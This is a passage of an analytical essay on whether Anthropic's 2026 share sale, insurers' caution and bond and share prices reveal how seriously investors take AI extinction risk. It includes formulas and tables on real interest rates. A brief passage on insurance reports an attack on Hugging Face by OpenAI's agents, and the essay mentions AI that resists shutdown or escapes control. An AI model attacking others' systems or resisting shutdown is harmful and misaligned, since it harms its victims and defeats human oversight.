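The filing is better evidence about facts than about probabilities. Anthropic states that its models do some of its safety research and that some of its staff are concerned about existential risk, and investors could sue if those statements were false. The company faces no comparable penalty for being vague about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The filing therefore strengthens the case that some of the conditions for losing control of AI are developing, but it does not show how likely anyone at the company thinks the worst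 outcome is.

The warning is even weaker evidence of what the people who bought the shares believed. Some will not have opened the 240,000-word document, and others will have dismissed the warning as legal boilerplate. A few may have believed it and bought anyway. Legally, the difference matters little, because buyers who lose money will find it hard to argue that they weren't told about a risk the company had disclosed.

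The filing was also not a very good guide to what Anthropic would do. Five weeks after it became public, Anthropic announced its training delay alone, although Mowshowitz had taken the filing to mean that the company would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay may be too short to count as a change of policy, but it suggests that the company was willing to give up more for safety than its lawyers had led investors to expect.

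## How investors talk, buy and insure

In November 2026 investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic, the largest share sale on record, about three weeks after the company had warned them in its S-1 that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Investors can have good reasons to buy the shares whether or not they fear extinction, so their purchases don't show whether they take the risk seriously, even though putting their own or their clients' money at stake ought to be better evidence of belief than what they say in an interview.

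### What investors say

After Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, a reporter asked people in finance whether they cared. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No", and that whether a company might end civilisation tended not to come up in his meetings.

Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the warnings helped the AI companies. If the models are that dangerous, he reasoned, other companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves and can no longer cut that spending. He also thought the attention was useful just before an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

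Singh's argument makes sense for hacking. A bank that expects criminals to attack it with AI may well buy AI to find its own weak spots first. The argument fails for superintelligence that has escaped human control, because a seller that cannot restrain such a system has no protection to sell. Investors who find the warnings encouraging are probably thinking of a danger that customers would survive and could still pay to guard against.

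Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds of endangering humanity, but he was "far less worried" about that than about an operational or security failure like the one at CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that the warnings, true or not, would prompt the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute theirs.

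Four interviews are a small sample, and Sarma and Singh are analysts who may not invest in the companies they study. Still, the interviewees' answers fit the Bank of America survey two months later, in which fund managers' main worries about AI were financial.

A few prominent investors take the danger much more seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped set up the Future of Life Institute and signed the 2023 extinction statement. He made one of the first investments in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Tallinn has said he makes such investments to displace money from people who care less about safety, though he has also worried that they help the technology spread. The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC in May 2025 that AI threatened humanity within our lifetimes.

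Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that expecting it to want to kill anyone is a category error. But a system could resist shutdown without wanting to kill anyone. Tallinn and Andreessen disagree about almost every aspect of this risk, yet both have invested in frontier AI, so a stake in an AI company is poor evidence of whether an investor takes the risk seriously.

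### The sale

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it raised the number to about 980 million and the price to $83, according to The Tech Portal. (The figure of 1.127 billion shares used earlier to calculate the company's maximum liability is consistent with banks having their usual option to buy a further 15 per cent.) Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. They had commercial reasons to invest, because companies that sell chips or data centre capacity gain if Anthropic can pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

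Small investors wanted the shares too. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for them, which would be about $16 billion.

Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and the price briefly reached $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17, about 17 per cent above the offer price, even though worries about the outlook for AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

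Many of the first day's buyers were probably not thinking about the long-term future, since someone who plans to sell within hours doesn't need a view on existential risk. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that more than 846 million shares changed hands. That is 86 per cent of the number Anthropic had sold. Traders can resell the same share several times, but some people who had bought at $83 evidently took a quick profit.

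### What the buyers agreed to

Buyers of Anthropic's public shares got very little control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
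|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one company | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, so the founders would win even if every other voter opposed them. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. Each also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the founders would lose money too if a delay lowered the share price.

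The trust is the more unusual part. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust elects four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but it could replace a majority of the board, which could then dismiss him. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve three-year terms and be elected in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider who wanted to take over the company and drop its safety policies would then need several years to replace the board.

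Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported in *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*.

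Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising that Anthropic would not rush a new model through training or release before it was confident that the model was safe and that people could control it. He also said the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. Investors who bought at $83 had committed their money the night before, but they are unlikely to have been surprised, because he had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

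Some observers expected these terms to put investors off. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the shares. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson complained that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. A discount of a few dollars for awkward governance would be hard to detect, because analysts disagreed so widely about revenue that early valuations of the shares ran from $92 at Morningstar to $300 at Arete Research.

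Investors have also accepted founders' control at Meta and Alphabet for years, for reasons unrelated to extinction, so accepting it at Anthropic does not show that they approve of its safety mission. They may have doubted that the founders and trustees would ever use their powers in a way that cost investors much money.

### The price after the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day the company announced a training delay of at least six weeks. Two automated MarketBeat reports, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* and *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, give the prices just before and after.

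| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | – | The Tech Portal |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% | CBS News |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | Business Today |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11% | MarketBeat |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | Ortutay |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | +35% | MarketBeat |
| 3 December, day's high | $123.20 | +48% | MarketBeat |

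Anthropic's share price reached a record high on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Reports of the company's total value can make the earlier dip look worse than it was. Scripps News described a fall from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion on 30 November, a drop of 35 per cent, but by the previous close the share price had fallen only 18 per cent from its opening level. Apparently only the $2 trillion figure counts employees' options and other shares that do not exist yet.

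Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares that day for reasons other than its caution. MSCI was adding the company to its main share indexes, so funds that copy those indexes would have to buy. An analyst had published a high estimate of its revenue. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but a trader who believed them might have concluded that its models were further ahead than anyone had realised. MarketBeat listed the delay itself as bad news for the shares.

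The price shows that the delay didn't frighten investors much. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and six weeks is short for someone who expects to hold the shares for years. The delay still costs money, because about $70 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due within 12 months, or roughly $1.3 billion a week, whether or not it is training a new model. A two-year pause would be a much better test of what shareholders will put up with.

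### Why people buy despite the warning

The simplest reason is disbelief. An investor who agrees with Andreessen can treat the extinction warning as legal boilerplate and spend her time on revenue forecasts. She has no reason to welcome safety delays unless they prevent smaller accidents that would drive customers away.

Other investors may believe the warning but see no way to protect themselves. Axios wrote, "Existential risk is hard to hedge." Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent still has to save for retirement, because she sees a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen. Selling her Anthropic shares would not make her safer, and she would miss the gains if AI succeeds without killing anyone. It is also unclear whether such fears affect share prices, because a more dangerous technology may also be more valuable for as long as people survive.

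A third kind of investor believes the warning and invests because of it. Amodei has long argued that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to lead. He hopes that if such a company makes a lot of money, its rivals will copy its safety practices in what he calls a "race to the top". Tallinn reasons similarly about displacing money from less careful investors.

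Many people who are worried about extinction reject this argument. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared shortly before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company is also speeding up. According to Ortutay, the research non-profit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei could reply that a careful company would have no influence on the others if it fell behind. He said in October that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models.

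Even an investor who accepts Amodei's argument can do little to advance it by buying shares on the stock market. Anthropic received about $79 billion from the new shares it sold in the offering, but anyone who has bought shares on the Nasdaq since then has paid another investor. This demand can still help the company a little, since a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later and to pay staff in shares. But the new owner has almost no power to keep the company careful if its founders change their minds. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to putting safety before commercial success.

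Nobody appears to have asked Anthropic's new shareholders which of these reasons applies to them. Some did not choose to buy the shares, because they own them through index funds.

### Large owners and shareholder votes

New York City's pension funds are an example of owners with little choice. The city's comptroller, Mark Levine, oversees the funds, which hold about $330 billion for more than 750,000 people. In a letter that became public on 15 October, he urged Amodei to pause Anthropic's IPO, writing that the company should concentrate on "unprecedented risks" instead of "proceeding headlong", according to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

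The funds had only about $7 million exposed to Anthropic at the time, or 0.002 per cent of their assets. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reported that this exposure would grow after the listing, because the city tracks the Russell 3000 index, which was due to include the new shares. The comptroller had asked Anthropic to wait, but his spokesperson said that the funds would then "automatically become long-term investors".

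Levine's letter is among the clearest statements on AI safety by anyone responsible for a large pool of money. He asked Anthropic to put safety ahead of a share sale, but the company went ahead with the sale five weeks later. His request is step 4 on the scale if he meant existential risk. He may not have, since the press accounts mention safety, security, governance and the pace of development but not extinction. He is also an elected politician, and the letter cost his funds nothing. Some of the city's funds have sold their fossil-fuel shares on principle, and excluding Anthropic in the same way would be a costlier signal.

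Shareholders of listed American companies can also put proposals to a vote. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. The best-known ones on AI asked companies for reports. In December 2023 about 21 per cent of votes at Microsoft supported a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to disclose how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. Its proposals won 37.5 per cent of the vote at Apple and about 43 per cent at Netflix.

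These figures are high for proposals that management opposed, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the one at Apple. But the unions were mainly concerned with jobs, discrimination and creative work. An investor could also vote for a report without expecting any disaster, because a report costs a company of that size almost nothing. None of the three proposals included a request for a company to slow down, or to explain how it would keep control of a system more capable than people.

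Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. When it does, the founders could defeat a proposal to stop training more powerful models, or one to abandon the safety mission and speed up, even if every public investor voted for it.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a strong incentive to think about AI disasters, because they may have to pay for them. So far they have offered AI companies much less cover than the companies want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that, according to insurers who specialise in AI, the largest developers may face legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million.

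George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest companies were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying so, since his company hopes to fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee helped to found, hopes to fill it too. Nick Studer of Marsh Risk, a large insurance broker, agreed that the industry had too little capacity but said this was changing.

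Insurers have begun to remove AI from ordinary policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described growing interest in such exclusions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quoted a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to underwriters, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. In December, however, the law firm Stewarts said in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that insurers had not yet widely adopted AI exclusions in cyber policies, which cover hacking. It said brokers and customers would fiercely resist them, since a cyber policy that excluded attacks by AI would lose much of its value.

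The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July shows where insurance might have gaps. According to Stewarts, a victim's cyber policy would probably still apply, because typical wordings cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The company that built the agents is in a weaker position, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover an attack on somebody else, and its cover for professional mistakes generally requires an allegation that it did something wrong. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that AI agents were raising new questions for insurers who had spent years defining what counts as a hack.

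The deeper difficulty is that AI can cause many losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The annual bill will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. The insurer can charge each company a little over $10,000 and keep modest reserves.

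Suppose instead that all 10,000 companies depend on the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion when the model fails. Signing up more customers makes the result steadier in the first case, but here it only makes the worst year more expensive. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warned of this risk, since businesses in unrelated industries often rely on the same few models and cloud providers.

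Governments can absorb some losses that would ruin an insurer, because they can tax and borrow. The United States limited the liability of nuclear plant operators in 1957 and began sharing the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers in 2002. Some people in the industry want a similar backstop for AI. It would make very large accidents easier to compensate, but a developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst losses has less reason to accept insurers' conditions. Underwriters often test an AI product before they cover it, and they may demand human approval for risky actions or a record of what an agent did.

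Insurers' caution is good evidence that they take large, simultaneous losses from AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how they view extinction, because insurers refuse to cover any new danger when they have too little claims history to set a price. Extinction would also leave nobody to claim, so a government backstop would not help, and an insurer could sell a policy against extinction cheaply however likely it thought extinction was.

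## Whether asset prices reflect the risk

Interest rates could reveal more about fear of extinction than insurance policies do, because people who expect to die soon have a reason to spend their money now instead of lending it. Long-term American interest rates, adjusted for expected inflation, rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026. Economic theory predicts roughly that rise if investors came to see a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. But the rise has more ordinary explanations, and the most detailed study so far found that rates fell around the release of new AI models. Share prices are even less informative, because somebody who fears superintelligence may value an AI company more highly than somebody who thinks AI is overrated.

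### Why people who expect to die save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates would rise if people expected AI to soon either kill everyone or make everyone rich. Saving is pointless for people who expect to die soon, and less useful for people who expect to be rich, because an extra dollar will matter less to them. In either case people would save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

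The simplest version of the argument is a formula:

r = ρ + m + γg

- r is the long-term real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want because they would rather have money now than later.
- m is the chance each year that humanity goes extinct.
- γ is how much people dislike uneven consumption. At γ = 1, a person whose consumption doubles gets half as much value from an extra dollar.
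- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

(Chow and colleagues count m as part of ρ and write γ as 1/σ, but the result is the same.)

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, consumption grows by 2% a year and nobody expects extinction. The real interest rate is then 1% + 0% + (1 × 2%) = 3%.

Now suppose people come to see a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. The yearly chance is:

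m = −ln(0.9) / 10 ≈ 1.05%

The real rate rises by 1.05 points to 4.05 per cent because lenders want compensation for the chance that everyone dies before the loan is repaid.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Points added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 2.23 |
| 50% | 6.93 |

The effect is modest unless people are very pessimistic.

Rapid growth would have a much larger effect if people were sure of it. Chow and colleagues took growth of 30 per cent a year as their benchmark for AI that goes well, and at that rate the formula gives a real interest rate of 31 per cent. But people are not sure, and with the same figures as before, a 10 per cent chance of a decade of such growth would add 0.99 points to the interest rate, almost exactly as much as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. We therefore can't tell from a one-point rise whether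 investors have become hopeful or frightened.

Some fears about AI would lower real interest rates instead. Chow and colleagues show that people save more when their future consumption is uncertain, in case they turn out to be poor. If γ is 1 and growth typically differs from its expected rate by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation), this lowers the real rate by half a percentage point. A worker who thinks AI will take her job but not kill her has a good reason to save. So does someone who expects a permanent AI-run dictatorship in which money still buys some protection, although that would also be an existential catastrophe.

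### The evidence for the theory

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and long-term professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The direction matches the theory, but the effect is half the size that γ = 1 implies. Growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

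"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" relies on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy, because it had no comparable data on extinction. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills people by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. But a dying parent may still save for her children, and extinction would remove that motive too, so the studies may understate its effect.

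When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar reasoning to conclude that investors did not expect transformative AI by 2043. It also suggested looking for a jump in the price of enjoyable goods as people rushed to spend their wealth before they died.

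Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. If AI produces goods that nobody can buy today, such as a drug that adds thirty healthy years to a person's life, people might save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Their claim about extinction would still hold, because people who expected to die before they could buy such goods would have no reason to save for them.

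### Interest rates in 2026

Yields on the US Treasury's inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS, are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. On 23 November 2026, the real yield was 2.58 per cent over five years, 2.78 per cent over ten and 3.19 per cent over thirty (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.903 per cent, the highest at such an auction since 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026). The yield at the equivalent auction a year before was 1.843 per cent (Enna, 2025).

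The difference is 1.06 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. Ten-year Treasury yields also first passed 5 per cent in mid-September, shortly after Anthropic insiders began warning that AI could kill everyone.

This is probably a coincidence. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) traced the climb to late February, when the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, and also cited persistently high inflation, expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again, and a large government deficit. AI companies were also borrowing heavily. Big technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*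 (2026). So AI may well have pushed up real interest rates simply because companies were borrowing to pay for data centres.

Analysts disagreed about the main cause of the rise in bond yields, and none of those cited here mentioned extinction. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) calculated that real yields accounted for about 92 per cent of the rise in ten-year yields since February, and blamed the volume of government and company debt. Invesco's *Rising yields won't break the economy or stocks* attributed the rise mostly to stronger economic growth. Its main evidence was that the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds, had barely changed over the past year. But *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026) reported that one estimate of the premium had reached a 12-year high by early October.

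The longer history of real yields also points to ordinary causes for their rise. The 30-year real yield rose from −0.6 per cent at the end of 2021 to 2.91 per cent in July 2026 (Richter 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). The Federal Reserve had pushed the yield below zero by buying a large share of all TIPS during the pandemic, and the yield began to climb when those purchases slowed, months before ChatGPT came out. In January 2000, when hardly any investors were thinking about superintelligence, the ten-year real yield was even higher, at 4.41 per cent.

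### What happened when companies released new models

If the level of interest rates has too many causes, one alternative is to look at how rates move when people learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US government bond yields changed in the weeks before and after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The paper, since updated, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

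Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They often began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Other news could have caused these movements, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a result as extreme as theirs about 4 per cent of the time using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time using 30 days. The second figure is too high to rule out luck. A second method, which shifted the bond data in time instead of changing the dates, gave weaker results.

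They also separated releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress from those that disappointed, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17, and the probability of getting that result by chance was below 1 per cent over the shorter period. Dropping two or three well-chosen releases could still make the result statistically insignificant.

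According to the formula, faster AI progress should have raised real rates by increasing expected growth, fear of extinction or both, but rates fell. Taken literally, this means that each new model made investors expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi use "extreme outcome" to mean extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters.

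They calculated that if the change in beliefs were entirely about extreme outcomes, the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points across all 30 releases. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93 per cent, or about one in four over a decade. It is hard to believe that bond traders thought the risk was that high in November 2022.

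Andrews and Farboodi found another reason to doubt that a lower perceived chance of extinction explains the whole fall in yields. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) equally worthless, so a smaller chance of it should raise both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more than TIPS of the same maturity, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expectations of inflation.

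Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower interest rates even if people expect faster growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people who buy safe bonds may lose income and want to save more. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), interest rates rise instead, because households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, even though nobody fears extinction.

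Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, thought that faster growth might make the government's debts look safer, since a richer country collects more tax. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. They could not rule out another possibility, that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and so push rates down.

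The market's reaction may also depend on the kind of model released. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers. Yields could have risen because investors worried about systems that nobody could recall, or because they expected cheap, widely available AI to speed up growth.

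Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, which seems fair if it means only that AI news moves government bond prices. The study provides no evidence that investors have grown more afraid of extinction. But it ends in December 2025, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar test for that year.

### Why fear might not reach bond prices

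Interest rates could also stay low because too few investors are frightened. As a rough average, if the owners of 5 per cent of all wealth saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and everyone else saw none, the real rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to detect. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose by 0.25 percentage points in four trading days as traders came to expect a tougher central bank, according to Federal Reserve figures in an earlier article also called *US-Anleihen* (2026).

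In theory, a few confident investors could move prices by betting heavily. A fund manager who expected fear of AI to spread could borrow long-term bonds and sell them, then buy them back for less once interest rates had risen. The trade would make money if other investors became frightened while he still had time to spend the profit, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

But he has to keep the bet going until they do. He pays the interest on the bonds he borrowed, and he may have to put up more money whenever their price rises. Ten-year Treasury yields fell from a peak of 5.36 per cent on 7 October 2026 to around 4.8 per cent in early November, because investors were selling AI shares and wanted something safer. That would have raised the price of a ten-year bond by a little over 4 per cent. Even if he was right about AI, a manager who had bet ten times his own money would have lost more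 than 40 per cent of it in a month, and his clients might well have left.

A bet against bonds can also pay off for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Richter notes that a 30-year Treasury bond sold in August 2020 was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar by July 2026. An investor who had bet against it because he feared superintelligence would have made a large profit, but because of inflation and Federal Reserve policy.

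### Why share prices cannot reveal the fear

Suppose an AI company will be worth $1 trillion if AI remains an ordinary technology, $10 trillion if superintelligence goes well and nothing if superintelligence ends humanity. An investor who gives these outcomes chances of 70, 20 and 10 per cent would value the company at:

0.7 × $1 trillion + 0.2 × $10 trillion + 0.1 × $0 = $2.7 trillion

Here is how that investor compares with three others.

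| Investor | AI stays ordinary | Superintelligence goes well | Humanity ends | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 100% | 0% | 0% | $1.0 trillion |
| Worried | 70% | 20% | 10% | $2.7 trillion |
| Optimist | 80% | 20% | 0% | $2.8 trillion |
| Alarmed | 20% | 30% | 50% | $3.2 trillion |

The alarmed investor would pay the most for the shares, despite thinking extinction is as likely as not. Fear of extinction lowers the price if nothing else changes, as the small gap between the worried investor and the optimist shows. But people who think superintelligence could kill everyone usually also think it could be extremely profitable, and their belief about profit affects the price much more. Outsiders see only the price, and $2.7 trillion would fit either a 19 per cent chance of a good outcome with no risk of extinction or a 24 per cent chance with a 50 per cent risk.

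The example leaves out several complications, most of which Chow and colleagues discuss. A government might seize the company that built superintelligence, in which case its shareholders would never receive the $10 trillion. A company whose shares the public cannot buy might build it first. Faster growth would raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today, so even good news about AI could lower share prices.

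Comparing the share prices of AI companies and supermarkets doesn't show whether investors fear extinction either, because extinction would wipe out both. If AI shares fall after a frightening incident while supermarket shares do not, investors are probably worried about lawsuits or regulation. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved unusually around most of the model releases. For the same reasons, the price investors paid in Anthropic's share sale can't show how many of them feared the product.

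### Hedging against AI

Some people may buy AI shares as a hedge against AI, meaning an investment that pays off if AI reduces their income. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and fears that AI will cut this to $20,000. If she owns $10,000 of AI shares and they become five times as valuable when that happens, the $40,000 gain makes up for her first year of lost income. She might accept a poor average return on the shares in exchange for this protection. If millions of workers did the same, their fear would push AI share prices up.

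According to Andrews and Farboodi, the economist Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that AI progress could raise share prices partly because investors are concerned about hedging, and partly because a disaster might make people poorer while some assets go on paying. Safe bonds would also become more valuable in such a disaster, so fear of a catastrophe that humanity survives could help explain why yields fell around model releases.

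Investors can't hedge against extinction by holding an asset, because no asset would be of any use afterwards. The closest thing to a hedge is to borrow money and spend it now. Someone who borrows $100,000 for ten years at 7 per cent, roughly the US mortgage rate in late 2026, owes about $197,000 at the end. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction before then, she expects to repay about $177,000 on average. That average falls below the $100,000 she borrowed only if she puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent or higher. Most banks would also ask what the loan was for, so even people who are quite frightened of extinction have little reason to try this.

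### Whether prediction markets do better

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price usually gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. Suppose one contract pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2036, and another pays $1 if it survives. The first is worth nothing, because no buyer would be alive to collect. The second pays out in every future where its owner can spend money, so a person who thought extinction 50 per cent likely would value it as highly as someone who thought it impossible.

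Neither of them would be keen to buy it, though. A trader who pays 99 cents for the survival contract gains one cent after ten years. A dollar in TIPS at 2.78 per cent would earn about 32 cents on top of inflation over the same period. Few people would trade such contracts seriously, and the price would mainly reflect how long they were willing to tie up their money.

Two people can get round the problem if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who did not expect AI to destroy the world, gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, the bet favours Yudkowsky only if the chance of disaster is above about 35 per cent. The bet is in effect a loan, and it works because Caplan trusts Yudkowsky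 to repay it. Strangers trading in a market would have to demand collateral, and a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has no extra money to spend before the disaster.

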